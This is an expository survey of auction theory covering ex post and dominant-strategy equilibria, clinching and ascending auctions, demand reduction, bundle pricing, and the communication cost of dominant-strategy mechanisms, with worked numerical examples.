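Write $s_i(v_i)$ for the plan that the designer prescribes to bidder $i$ when her valuation is $v_i$, and $u_i$ for her payoff. The prescribed strategies form an *ex post equilibrium* if

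$$u_i\big(s_i(v_i),\, s_{-i}(v_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(s_i',\, s_{-i}(v_{-i})\big)$$

for every bidder, every valuation $v_i$, every list of rival valuations $v_{-i}$ and every alternative plan $s_i'$. For dominance, the same inequality would have to hold with any plans at all in place of $s_{-i}(v_{-i})$. "Ex post" means "after the fact": even after learning everyone's values, no bidder wishes she had bid differently.

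*Efficiency and Pricing in Combinatorial Auctions and the Impact of Side Constraints* (Ziegler, 2012) compares ex post equilibrium with the weaker Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder does best on average, given the probabilities of the others' values. A bidder in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium has to speculate about her rivals' values and strategies. In an ex post equilibrium, she can ignore their values but still has to trust them to follow their equilibrium strategies.

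In a sealed-bid auction, truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium exactly when the auction is strategyproof. Any report a rival could send is truthful for some valuation, so if truthful reporting is best whenever rivals are truthful, it is best whatever they report. This argument can fail in an auction with several rounds, such as the serial second-price auction, because a rival can react to what he sees, and his plan may not be truthful for any valuation.

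Theorists often require the inequality to hold from every point of the auction onward, so that the equilibrium does not depend on empty threats. Lavi and Oren use this version in *Side-Communication Yields Efficiency of Ascending Auctions*. Under complete information, such an equilibrium is subgame-perfect, and no bidder's plan uses what she knows about the others' values.

### Why sell in rounds at all

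VCG takes one round and is both strategyproof and efficient, so a seller needs a reason to use a multi-round auction instead. *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Parkes, 2006) gives the effort of working out values as a central reason. To learn what one set of landing slots is worth, an airline may have to solve a scheduling problem, a marketing problem and a revenue problem. In an efficient sealed-bid auction, it would have to do this for every possible set.

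Rising prices let bidders skip much of this work. Suppose three bidders value a single item at 10, 8 and 6. Once the two strongest have bid the price up to just above 8, the auctioneer knows who should win and what the Vickrey price is. The bidder with a value of 6 need not say anything, and the winner has shown only that her value is above 8. When there are many items, each bidder can also see from the prices which bundles she has a realistic chance of winning.

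Bidders may also want to keep their values secret. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, imagines a builder who wins a government contract with a truthful bid of \$100 million when the next bid is \$150 million. The builder still has to negotiate with banks, unions and licensing boards, who can all see that he has \$50 million to spare. A builder who foresees this will bid above his cost. In an open auction with falling prices, he would win as soon as his last rival left, at about \$150 million, and nobody would learn his cost.

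Another reason is distrust of the auctioneer. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who ran second-price auctions and admitted to charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

Akbarpour and Li model an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. She can break the rules as long as what each bidder sees could have happened if she had followed them. In a second-price auction, for example, she can invent a rival bid, because the winner cannot tell it from a genuine one. An auction is *credible* if no such deviation earns the auctioneer more than following the rules does.

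They study auctions of one item that maximise the seller's expected revenue, where bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same distribution and only the winner pays. Such an auction can have any two of the properties in the table, but not all three.

| Auction, with the best reserve price | Sealed-bid | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
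| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

The auctioneer in an ascending auction could also pretend that a rival is still bidding. But she does not know the remaining bidder's limit, and if she pushes the price past it, he leaves and she loses the sale. Akbarpour and Li prove that, above the optimal reserve price, this risk is enough to deter her from doing this.

*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) uses cryptography to get around the trilemma. Bidders commit to bids that they can reveal later but cannot change. Under a condition on the distribution of values, the auction is strategyproof and credible and needs only two rounds.

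### Objections to VCG that rounds do not answer

Rothkopf knew of nobody who had run a general VCG auction in real commerce, and his thirteen reasons are meant to explain why. Holding an auction in multiple rounds clearly helps with the effort of preparing bids, the exposure of confidential values and the invented bids, but it helps much less with the rest of his list.

Collusion is harder to sustain in a first-price auction than in a sealed Vickrey auction or an ascending auction. Suppose one bidder values an item at \$100 and bribes her only rival, who values it at \$90, to let her have it for \$10. In the Vickrey auction she bids \$100, so if he cheats, he still loses and forfeits the bribe. In the ascending auction she can outbid him immediately if he cheats. In the first-price auction she has to bid \$10 to pay \$10, so he can take the item by bidding \$11.

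Bidders who expect to lose may also not take part. Rothkopf supposes that one bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and her rival's anything from 5 to 10. When her value is below 5, she has no chance of winning, so she loses nothing by staying out. But if she stays out in those cases, the seller's expected revenue falls from 4.58 to 3.33. If taking part has even a tiny cost, staying out is strictly better for her, and the same is true in an ascending auction.

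Holding an auction in rounds also doesn't help bidders who can't finance bids up to their values. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at \$85 million but could finance only \$65 million. The bidder stopped at \$65 million, and the seller had no way of knowing that his value was higher.

Other objections concern the VCG payments, so they apply to any auction that arrives at those payments, however many rounds it takes. Suppose one bidder values a set of three items at 2, a second values the set at 3, and neither places any value on a smaller set. The second bidder would normally win and pay 2. If he instead enters under three false names, each bidding 1 for a different item, all three names win. Removing any one name would leave the remaining bidders with a total value of at most 2, which they already get, so each name pays nothing.

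A series of auctions creates a different problem. In an example that Rothkopf takes from Adam Juda, a concrete maker needs one ton of sand before Wednesday, and a supplier will hold one Vickrey auction for a ton on Monday and another on Tuesday. Her best bid on Monday depends on how much competition she expects on Tuesday. The same would be true if both were ascending auctions.

### Clinching identical units

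For one item, the ascending clock reproduces the second-price result. In 2004, the economist Lawrence Ausubel published a counterpart for several identical units, the *clinching auction*. The auctioneer raises a single price, and each bidder states how many units she wants at that price. She can lower this number as the price rises but never increase it. Whenever her rivals together want fewer units than are for sale, she is certain to win the units left over. She *clinches* them at the current price, and later price increases do not affect what she pays for them.

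Suppose the seller has three units. Ann values a first unit at 12, a second at 8 and a third at 3. Ben's values are 9 and 5, and Cal's are 7 and 2. Everyone bids *sincerely*, meaning each bidder asks for the number of units worth more to them than the current price.

| Price | Ann wants | Ben wants | Cal wants | Clinched at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | nothing |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | nothing |
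| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | nothing |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Ann, one unit |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Ann, one unit; Ben, one unit |

At a price of 5, Ben stops bidding for a second unit. He and Cal now want only two of the three units between them, so Ann clinches one. At 7, Cal leaves, and Ann and Ben each clinch one of the remaining two. Ann pays 5 + 7 = 12, and Ben pays 7.

These are the VCG payments. Without Ann, the three units would be worth at most 9 + 7 + 5 = 21 to the others. With her, they get only Ben's 9, so she pays 12. Without Ben, the units would be worth at most 12 + 8 + 7 = 27 to Ann and Cal. With him, they get 20, so he pays 7.

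Ann's own demand does not set the price of any unit she clinches. If Ben and Cal bid sincerely, their values alone set her prices at 5 for the first unit, 7 for the second and 9 for the third. She values the units at 12, 8 and 3, so she does best to buy two, and sincere bidding gets her two. If Ben and Cal had other values, she would face other rising prices, but because her marginal values fall, she would still do best to keep asking for units until the price passed her value for the next one. Sincere bidding is therefore an ex post equilibrium.

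The argument fails for a bidder with complements. If one unit is worth 2 to her and two are worth 20, she has to decide whether to buy the first at a price above 2 before she knows what the second will cost.

Even with falling marginal values, sincere bidding is not a dominant strategy if bidders can see one another's demands. Suppose Ben plans to drop out at once if Ann opens by demanding two units, and otherwise to demand two units himself until the price passes 12. If Ann opens sincerely by demanding three, she wins one unit at a price of 7 and earns 5. If she opens by demanding two, Ben drops out, and she gets both units for about 2 in total and earns about 18. Ben's plan is foolish, because he pays 15 for units worth 14 to him when Ann demands three, but a dominant strategy must do at least as well as any alternative even against foolish plans. If the auctioneer showed bidders only the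 price, sincere bidding would be dominant again, because Ben could not react to Ann's demand.

### Demand reduction

A more familiar ascending auction charges every winner the same price per unit, the price at which demand first falls to the supply. If everyone bids sincerely in the example, the auction stops at a price of 7. Ann pays 14 for two units worth 20 to her and earns 6.

Ann can do better by understating her demand, which economists call *demand reduction*. If she cuts her demand to one unit when the price reaches 5, just as Ben cuts his, total demand falls to three and the auction ends. She gets one unit for 5 and earns 7. This costs the seller 6, because revenue drops from 21 to 15. It is also inefficient, because Cal gets a unit that is worth 7 to him but 8 to Ann. Clinching removes Ann's incentive to do this, because winning a second unit no longer raises the price of her first.

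The incentive can be much stronger. Suppose only two units are for sale, Ann values each at 10, and Ben values each at 7.5. Both know these values, and they bid in turn, starting from a price of 1. At each turn, a bidder can agree to split the units, one each, at the current price, demand both units at a price 1 higher, or leave. If Ann keeps demanding both units until Ben gives up, she gets them at 8 each and earns 4.

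Backward induction shows that this never happens. At a price of 7, Ben would settle if it were his turn, since one unit still earns him 0.5 and he can gain nothing at 8 or above. If it were Ann's turn at 7, she would raise the price to 8 and drive him out, because that would earn her 4 and settling would earn her only 3.

At a price of 6, either bidder would settle. Ann gets 4 by settling and would get only 3 by raising, since Ben would then settle at 7. Ben gets 1.5 by settling and nothing by raising, since Ann would then drive him out. At every lower price, the other bidder would settle on the next turn, so raising would only increase the price a bidder pays for their own unit. Whoever moves first therefore settles at the opening price of 1.

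Ann earns 9 and Ben earns 6.5, while the seller collects 2, compared with about 15 under sincere bidding. Total value is 17.5, but would be 20 if Ann had both units. Ausubel and Jesse Schwartz analysed alternating auctions of this type in 1999 and also found that the only subgame-perfect equilibrium divides the units at the opening price.

Bidders in real auctions have found ways to propose such deals. Lavi and Oren write that most bids in some American spectrum auctions were multiples of \$1,000, but a few bidders added odd dollar amounts, most probably as signals to their rivals. In an auction of mobile licences in the Netherlands, one firm stopped bidding after another threatened to sue it for damages if it continued.

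### Different items and the limits of item prices

If losers pay nothing, an ascending auction with an efficient ex post equilibrium must charge VCG payments. In any auction with rounds, a bidder can act as if she had a different valuation, and rivals who follow their strategies will respond as if she really had it. In an ex post equilibrium, she must never gain by doing this. The same condition makes a sealed-bid auction strategyproof, and essentially only VCG meets it among efficient auctions in which losers pay nothing.

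The obvious way to sell different items is to put a price on each one and raise the prices of those in excess demand. *The English Auction with Differentiated Commodities* (Gul and Stacchetti, 2000) proves that if all valuations satisfy gross substitutes and everyone bids sincerely, prices stop at the lowest level that clears the market, and the allocation is efficient. These prices equal the VCG payments when every bidder wants only one item, but in general they can be higher.

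An example from Lavi and Oren has two items and two bidders, here called Dora and Eli.

| | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Eli | 10 | 5 | 14 |

At first, both bidders want both items, so both prices rise. At a price of 2, Dora stops asking for B, since adding it to A is worth only 12 − 10 = 2 to her. Then only the price of A rises, until it reaches 8, where Dora would be just as happy with B at 2 as with A at 8. The two prices then rise together until A costs 9 and B costs 3. At that point Eli stops asking for A, because adding it to B is worth only 14 − 5 = 9 to him. Dora gets A for 9, and Eli gets B for 3.

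The VCG payments are 9 and 2. Eli pays 1 too much because his bidding on A made Dora turn to B and push up its price. He could have saved that 1 by dropping A when it reached 8. But he couldn't have known this during the auction, and if Dora's values had been different, he might have won both items by staying in.

Charging some other amount at the end does not solve the problem. Gul and Stacchetti showed that no auction with a single rising path of item prices gathers enough information to compute VCG payments for all gross-substitutes valuations. Their proof needed at least four items and three bidders. Lavi and Oren proved that even with two items and two bidders, the standard ascending auction has no efficient ex post equilibrium unless the bidders can talk to each other.

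If the bidders can communicate, one short message is enough. When the price of A reaches 8, they exchange a single signal, and Dora stops bidding on B. They keep competing for A until Eli drops out at 9, and he gets B for 2. Lavi and Oren prove that strategies of this kind form an efficient ex post equilibrium whenever two items are substitutes. Signalling between bidders makes efficiency possible in this setting, although regulators have tended to treat it as a threat to efficiency.

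### Personal prices for bundles

A seller who does not want her bidders talking can use more elaborate prices instead. In *On Ascending Vickrey Auctions for Heterogeneous Objects*, de Vries, Schummer and Vohra (2005) designed an auction in which the auctioneer quotes each bidder her own price for every bundle. They derived it from a linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem) whose solution gives the efficient allocation. A well-known algorithm solves such programs by adjusting auxiliary variables step by step, and in this program those variables can serve as prices.

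In each round, the bidders report all their favourite bundles at current prices. The auctioneer looks for an allocation that earns the most revenue at those prices and gives every bidder one of her favourites. If there is none, the auctioneer picks a group of bidders whom she cannot satisfy together but could satisfy if any one of them were left out. She raises the price of every bundle these bidders reported and starts another round.

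With Dora and Eli, all prices start at 0 and both ask for the pair, so each one's price for the pair rises by 1 per round. After two rounds, Dora likes A alone at 0 as much as the pair at 2. She then asks for either, and both prices rise for her from then on. After eleven rounds, the prices are as follows.

| | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora's prices | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| Eli's prices | 7 | 2 | 11 |

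Dora would now earn 1 from any of the three bundles, and Eli would earn 3 from any of his. The seller can collect at most 11, which she can do by selling A to Dora for 9 and B to Eli for 2. The auction ends with Dora and Eli paying these amounts, which are the VCG payments that an auction with item prices could not reach.

*Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions* (Blumrosen and Nisan) shows that this complexity is hard to avoid when valuations can take any form. Suppose one bidder values A and B together at 2, A alone at α, and B alone at β, where α and β are both below 1. Her rival values any non-empty bundle at 2. The efficient allocation gives each bidder one item, and the auctioneer needs to know whether α or β is larger to decide which item each should get.

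While both item prices are below 1, the first bidder always asks for the pair, so the auctioneer learns nothing. To learn anything, she has to raise one of the prices above 1. If she raises the price of A above 1, the bidder will never ask for A alone, because prices cannot fall, and so she cannot learn α. Giving each bidder separate item prices does not help.

Bundle prices that are the same for everyone fail in a similar way. In Blumrosen and Nisan's example with four items, one bidder values AC and BD at 2 each and CD at α. The other bidder values AB and CD at 2 each and BD at β, with α and β again below 1. The efficient allocation depends on whether α or β is larger. The first bidder won't ask for CD until BD costs more than 1, and by then the second bidder will never ask for BD. The same holds with the bidders and the two bundles swapped, so the bids can reveal α or β but not both.

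These failures occur even if every bidder answers honestly, so strategic behavior does not cause them. With $m$ items and $n$ bidders, neither kind of simple pricing can guarantee more than a fraction $\max\{4/n, 4/\sqrt{m}\}$ of the best possible welfare, which is a fifth with 400 items and 20 bidders.

Complements cause a further difficulty that personal bundle prices alone do not solve. Suppose Fay wants only A and Gus wants only B, each worth 10 to them, while Hal wants the pair, worth 12. Fay and Gus should win, and VCG charges each of them 12 − 10 = 2. But prices clear the market only if Fay and Gus pay at least 12 in total, since otherwise the seller would rather sell to Hal. If the auction stops at, say, 6 each, Fay and Gus each have a reason to hold back and let the other pay more of the 12 needed to outbid Hal.

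Parkes and Ungar (2002), in *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction*, keep the bidding open longer, until the prices would also clear the market with any one bidder missing. In the example, this happens at prices of 10 for Fay, 10 for Gus and 12 for Hal. Each winner then gets a discount equal to the revenue the seller would lose, at those prices, if that winner were absent. The seller could collect 20 with everyone present and 12 without Fay, so Fay's discount is 8 and she pays 2. The same holds for Gus.

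Parkes and Ungar proved that sincere bidding is an ex post equilibrium of this auction for all valuations, including those with complements. But the seller receives 4 for items that Hal would have bought for 12. Goeree and Lien point out in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions* (2016) that bidders may see such results as unfair, and that the seller may be tempted to take the better offer instead.

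The number of possible bundles doubles with each extra item, so there are soon too many personal bundle prices to manage. Ziegler shows that plain item prices can support an efficient ex post equilibrium if bidders reveal more in each round. Each bidder bids on every bundle of value to her, not only her favourite, and the auctioneer computes Vickrey payments at the end. The rounds were meant to save effort, and this rule gives up much of that saving. In simulations with 15 items, which form 32,767 bundles, Ziegler also limited bidders to ten bids per round. The limit removed the guarantee of efficiency, but the auction still achieved more than 92% of the best possible welfare on average.

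### Ex post equilibria that waste most of the value

An ex post equilibrium guarantees that no bidder will regret her bids, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose that in a second-price auction Ben always bids 12 and Ann always bids 0, and everyone knows that Ann's value is never above 12. Neither can gain by changing bids, whatever their values are, so this is an ex post equilibrium. Ben gets the item for nothing even when it is worth 1 to him and 11 to Ann.

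In that example Ben bids more than his value. *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (Rozen and Smorodinsky, 2018) gives an example in which nobody overbids. There are $N$ bidders and $N$ items, and each bidder wants a different item. Any bundle containing her item is worth 1 to her, except the full set, which is worth slightly more, $1 + \varepsilon$. Giving each bidder her item would produce a welfare of $N$.

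Now suppose every bidder reports her true value for the full set and zero for everything else. VCG gives the full set to one of them, and welfare is $1 + \varepsilon$. With 50 bidders, almost 98% of the possible value is lost.

No bidder can do better by also reporting her value for her own item. The others have reported zero for every smaller bundle, so according to their reports, the items she leaves are worthless to them. VCG would therefore charge her as much for one item as for all of them, and she gains nothing by asking for only one. This holds whatever the others' values are, so the equilibrium is ex post, but it depends on how they bid. If another bidder had reported truthfully, a single item could have cost her much less.

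Ron Holzman and colleagues had earlier studied a family of such equilibria, in which all bidders agree to bid only on certain bundles. Rozen and Smorodinsky prove that if each bidder's bundles include the full set, welfare is at least $1/N$ of the maximum, so their example is close to the worst case.

They also trace these equilibria to the fact that everybody in an auction knows in advance that getting all the items is the best outcome for each bidder. This shared knowledge is enough to support equilibria in which bidders bid on little besides the full set of items. If a bidder's valuation could rank the possible allocations in any order, the only ex post equilibria of VCG would be truthful ones, apart from adding a constant to every reported value.

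Bidders may even find the wasteful equilibrium convenient because each of them sends only one number. With 50 items, a truthful VCG report contains about $10^{15}$ numbers.

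## How much communication dominant strategies require

An auctioneer can avoid collecting enormous reports by asking bidders short questions over several rounds. But the bidders can then react to one another, which often destroys dominant strategies. Computer scientists have worked out how many more bits an auction needs to preserve dominant strategies, and for some kinds of bidders the increase is so large that nobody could run the auction.

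### Counting bits

The *communication complexity* of a task is the number of bits the participants must exchange in the worst case if they use the best possible procedure. It does not include the time they spend on computation. For auctions, researchers usually assume a *blackboard model*, in which bidders write messages on a blackboard that everyone can see. The messages so far determine who writes next, and the final contents determine the allocation and the payments.

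With $m$ items, theorists treat communication as feasible if the number of bits grows like a power of $m$, and infeasible if it grows exponentially. For 50 items, $m^2$ is only 2,500, but a full report of an arbitrary valuation, with $2^m$ values at 32 bits each, would take about 4.5 petabytes. Even if bidders are restricted to gross-substitutes valuations, identifying a bidder's valuation can take a number of bits exponential in $m$, because there are so many such valuations.

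According to the *revelation principle*, any outcome that an auction can reach in ex post equilibrium can also be reached in dominant strategies. The auctioneer asks all the bidders to report their full valuations at once, works out how the original auction would have gone, and imposes its allocation and payments. In this sealed-bid auction, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy whenever it is an ex post equilibrium. Requiring dominant strategies therefore never rules out an outcome that is possible in ex post equilibrium, but reaching it may take far more communication.

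Requiring dominant strategies increases the communication an auction needs at most exponentially. If the original auction takes $c$ bits, the blackboard can pass through only about $2^c$ different states. Instead of her valuation, each bidder can submit a table with her reply to each state, and the auctioneer can play out the auction from the tables. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020) point out this bound in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* and give the first example in which the increase is exponential.

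### Rewarding one message and punishing another

The construction starts from a simpler case in which Ann and Ben have to divide $m$ items into two equal halves. Ann cares about only one split. She values one half of it at 4, the other at 1, and any other set of that size at 0. For every possible split, Ben values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The efficient allocation uses Ann's split and gives Ben the half he wants.

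Suppose Ann names her favourite half, and Ben then says which half he wants. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium here, even without payments. It isn't a dominant strategy for Ann, because Ben might plan to take whichever half she names. She would then get 1 by telling the truth and 4 by naming the half she likes less.

A simple change fixes the problem in this case. Ann announces only how she wants to split the items, not which half she prefers. A false split would give her nothing, and Ben can't react to her preference because she hasn't announced it, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

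The remedy fails when there are two separate collections of $m$ items and each bidder's total value is the sum of their values for what they get from each. Ann announces a split of each collection, and Ben can base his reply about one collection on her split of the other.

| Ann announces | Ben leaves her | Ann's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Her true split of both collections | The worse half of each | 1 + 1 = 2 |
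| Her true split of the first, a false split of the second | The better half of the first, and a worthless set | 4 + 0 = 4 |

Ben doesn't know which halves Ann prefers, so he could follow this plan only by luck, but a dominant strategy has to be best against every plan, including this one. Dividing the collections one after the other doesn't help, because Ben can still base his reply about the second on what Ann said about the first.

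A designer can protect an auction against such plans in two ways. The first is to make Ben commit before he sees Ann's message, so that his behaviour can't depend on it. The second is to ensure that an honest message gets Ann a good outcome whatever Ben does afterwards. The second way is impossible here, because efficiency requires Ben's preferences to decide which halves Ann gets. So Ben has to commit in advance, which means saying which half he wants in every possible split, and this takes one bit per split.

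With 50 items in each collection, there are about $6 \times 10^{13}$ splits of each. The version with an ex post equilibrium takes only 94 bits: Ann names one split of each collection, using 46 bits per split, and Ben replies with two bits. Rubinstein and colleagues proved that any dominant-strategy auction that always finds the efficient allocation needs a number of bits that grows roughly like $2^m$. They extended the result to auctions with payments by adding types of Ann who don't care what they get.

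They also found that keeping bidders honest in an ex post equilibrium can take exponentially more communication than when bidders simply follow instructions. In their example, a short exchange settles the allocation, but the payment that keeps Ann honest has to encode a long string that only Ben knows.

### Identical units and gross substitutes

Few real bidders have preferences like Ann's and Ben's, but Dobzinski and colleagues found the same kind of gap in two settings that computer scientists had considered easy.

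Suppose an auctioneer sells $m$ identical units to two bidders, Ann and Ben, whose marginal values fall as they get more units. To find the efficient allocation, the auctioneer needs the point where one more unit would be worth less to Ann than it is to Ben. Ann's marginal value falls as she gets more units and Ben's rises as he gets fewer, so the auctioneer can use binary search. The auctioneer starts with an equal division, asks both bidders for their marginal values there, and learns which of them should get more. Each step halves the range of possible divisions, so 20 steps are enough for a million units. If each marginal value takes 40 bits, the search uses 1,600 bits, since each step needs two values. The VCG payments need only a few more numbers.

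These payments make honesty an ex post equilibrium, but they also let each bidder reward or punish the other. Suppose Ann and Ben are bidding for two units. Ben values a first unit at 9 and a second at 1. Ann values a first unit at 6 and a second at less than 6. The efficient allocation gives them one unit each, and Ben pays what a second unit would have been worth to Ann.

Suppose both bidders first announce their values for one unit, and then their values for a second. Ann could plan to claim that a second unit is worth 4 to her if Ben announces 9, and 2 if he announces 8. If Ben's true value is 9, he would then earn 9 − 4 = 5 by telling the truth and 9 − 2 = 7 by lying. The plan doesn't hurt Ann, because her claim affects neither what she gets nor what she pays.

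Ann can't do this if she has to state her value for a second unit in the first round. That adds little to her message when there are two units, but with $m$ units the same argument applies to almost every number of units she might end up with, so her first message has to reveal almost her entire valuation. Dobzinski and colleagues proved that any dominant-strategy auction that always finds the efficient allocation, and charges nothing to a bidder who gets nothing, needs at least on the order of $m \log m$ bits of communication. For a million units, that is about 20 million bits, up to a constant factor.

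The other setting is an auction of $m$ different items to bidders with gross-substitutes valuations. The auctioneer can find the efficient allocation and the VCG payments with a number of bits polynomial in $m$, and this much communication is enough for an ex post equilibrium. A dominant-strategy equilibrium requires a number of bits exponential in $m$, even with only two bidders.

Both results concern auctions that must find the best allocation every time. For identical units with falling marginal values, a seller can avoid most of this communication by accepting slightly less welfare. Dobzinski and colleagues designed a dominant-strategy auction that guarantees at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the best possible welfare, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. The number of questions it requires is polynomial in the number of bidders, $\log m$ and $1/\varepsilon$, so it stays manageable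 even if the seller will give up only 1% of the welfare. They did not know whether a similar auction was possible for gross substitutes.

### When approximate efficiency is also expensive

Qiu (2026) proved in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* that it is not. The bounds cover deterministic auctions that never pay bidders and never leave an honest bidder with a loss. They apply to gross-substitutes valuations, general valuations and a class between the two called XOS.

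A valuation is *XOS* if it is the maximum of several additive valuations. For example, a bidder who plans to open either a café or a bookshop might add up what a set of items would be worth in each business, and value the set at the larger total. Every submodular valuation is XOS.

Let the *approximation ratio* be the best possible welfare divided by the welfare that an auction guarantees, so that 1 is perfect. If bidders may exchange at most $2^\gamma$ bits, with $\gamma$ between $\log m$ and $m$, Qiu proved that the ratio must grow at least as fast as

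- $(m/\gamma)^{1/7}$ for gross substitutes,
- $(m/\gamma)^{1/5}$ for XOS valuations,
- $m/\gamma$ for general valuations.

An existing auction achieves the bound for general valuations, up to a constant factor. The table compares the bounds for about a million items ($m = 2^{20}$) and a limit of $2^{32}$ bits (half a gigabyte), omitting constant factors. The middle column gives the ratios that bidders could reach with a polynomial number of bits if they followed instructions. For XOS and general valuations, those ratios come from the survey of earlier results in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025).

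| Valuations | Bidders follow instructions | Lower bound for dominant strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 4.4 |
| XOS | 1.6 | 8 |
| General | 1,024 | 32,768 |

The numbers in the last column only illustrate how the bounds grow, because they leave out large constants. For gross substitutes, Qiu's proof doesn't rule out any approximation ratio until there are more than $10^{20}$ items. The proof shows that no dominant-strategy auction with a polynomial number of bits can keep its losses bounded as the number of items grows, but such an auction might still do well with 50 items.

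The proof follows an approach that Dobzinski and colleagues used for general valuations. They showed that a good dominant-strategy auction can be turned into a good procedure with a single round of simultaneous messages, and that no such procedure exists unless the messages are extremely long.

The hard case for a single round has many groups of bidders, and each bidder has an exponentially long list of bundles she might want. In every group, one hidden bidder has a high value for a special bundle. The special bundles of different groups don't overlap, but the other bundles on the lists share items, so nearly all the available welfare comes from finding the hidden bidder in each group. The bidders don't know which bundle on their lists is the special one, so in a single round they would have to report on far too many bundles.

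With several rounds, the auctioneer could first find out which bundles matter and then ask about only those. Requiring dominant strategies prevents this, because honesty must then be a bidder's best choice whatever her rivals plan to do. If her honest first message didn't already secure her a good outcome, her rivals could plan to treat her badly after that message and well after a different one, and she would gain by lying. The first messages must therefore already contain enough information to find a good allocation, so the auctioneer could stop after one round.

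For gross substitutes, these results prove that dominant strategies can require much more communication than ex post equilibrium, because VCG finds the best allocation in ex post equilibrium with a polynomial number of bits. For XOS and general valuations, they prove only that auctions with dominant strategies do worse than protocols whose bidders are assumed to follow instructions. The best deterministic ex post auctions known for general valuations have an approximation ratio of about $m/\log m$, no better than the best dominant-strategy auction. Nobody has shown whether a better ex post auction exists.

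The best ratio that dominant-strategy auctions can achieve for gross substitutes is also unknown. The best known deterministic ones have a ratio of roughly $\sqrt{m}$, far above Qiu's lower bound. Most of these auctions use only one round. The auctioneer fixes a limited set of allocations in advance, asks all bidders at once for their values for the bundles in them, and runs VCG on that set. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, but the set may not include the best allocation.

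### Why two bidders can be different

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this. In *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, Dobzinski (2018) proved that with two bidders and a rich enough class of valuations, any ex post auction can be converted into a dominant-strategy auction with only a polynomial increase in communication.

The proof uses the fact that in an ex post equilibrium, each bidder in effect faces a *menu*, a list of prices for all the bundles. The menu depends only on the other bidder's valuation, and she gets a bundle that is best for her at those prices. If there are few possible menus, the conversion takes little communication. Ann and Ben simultaneously announce which menu the other will face, and each then chooses from a menu that can no longer change. Breaking ties between equally good bundles may take some extra messages. In the example with two collections,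 this kind of early commitment took too much communication.

For general valuations, an auction that uses $c$ bits can have at most $2^c$ menus, so Ann can name Ben's menu in $c$ bits. If two bidders have different menus and each values every bundle at its price on her own menu, both earn zero. Some bundle is cheaper on one menu than on the other, so at least one of the bidders would profit if they swapped menus. The messages must differ between these cases, so each menu needs its own sequence of messages, and $c$ bits allow only $2^c$ sequences.

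This argument needs a class of valuations rich enough to include bidders whose values match the menus. Dobzinski proved similar bounds for subadditive and XOS valuations, and for submodular valuations when the menus contain few distinct prices. (A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.)

Gross-substitutes valuations are not a rich enough class. Suppose Ben would pay 4 for item A, 4 for item B, and 4 for both. In a VCG auction, Ann pays the value Ben loses because of her purchase, so her menu lists either item at 0 and the pair at 4. A bidder whose values matched these prices would treat the items as complements, which no gross-substitutes bidder does. The number of menus can therefore be much larger than $2^c$. Under VCG, each of Ben's possible valuations gives Ann a different menu, so specifying the menu takes as many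 bits as specifying his valuation. The ex post auction needs little communication because it finds Ann's best bundle without revealing the whole menu.

The example from Rubinstein and colleagues also has two bidders, but their valuations are limited to a few special kinds, so the theorem doesn't apply there either. With more than two bidders, the theorem's conclusion can fail even when the class of valuations is rich. Dobzinski and colleagues constructed an auction with three bidders and general valuations that needs $c$ bits of communication in ex post equilibrium but a number exponential in $c$ in dominant strategies. When Ann has two rivals, her menu depends on both their valuations, so neither rival can announce it alone.

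### Randomness and private channels

Many of these limits apply only to deterministic auctions. If the auctioneer instead chooses at random among several dominant-strategy auctions before the bidding starts, honesty is a dominant strategy whichever auction is drawn. For general valuations, such a randomized auction achieves an approximation ratio of about $\sqrt{m}$ with a polynomial number of bits, which is as good as would be possible if bidders simply followed instructions. For XOS valuations, the best known ratio for these auctions grows as $(\log \log m)^2$, far more slowly than Qiu's lower bound for deterministic auctions.

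Qiu designed a randomised auction for two submodular bidders that guarantees about 62% of the best possible welfare on average. The auctioneer gives away some items at random. For each remaining item, both bidders simultaneously state how much value it would add to what they already have. The higher bidder may buy the item at the price the other bidder stated, but doesn't have to.

Honesty is a dominant strategy because an item never adds more to a submodular bidder's total after she has bought other things. Stating her true number lets her buy every item that could earn her a profit. Overstating it would only add items that cost more than they could ever be worth to her. Before this result, nobody knew how to guarantee more than half of the best welfare for two submodular bidders with a polynomial number of bits, even in ex post equilibrium.

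But Qiu also proved that guaranteeing 99.99% of the best welfare for two bidders takes an exponential number of bits, even with randomisation and even for a narrow subclass of gross substitutes. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Pro, produced most of this proof after Qiu supplied a related result about single-round procedures.

The blackboard is part of the problem, since Ben can punish Ann for her message only if he learns something about it. In the clinching auction, hiding the bidders' demands from one another makes sincere bidding dominant again. An auctioneer could try the same in other auctions by communicating with each bidder over a private channel. Among the problems they study, Dobzinski and colleagues know of only one where this would help, an auction that sells several copies of each item. They leave open whether private channels help more generally.

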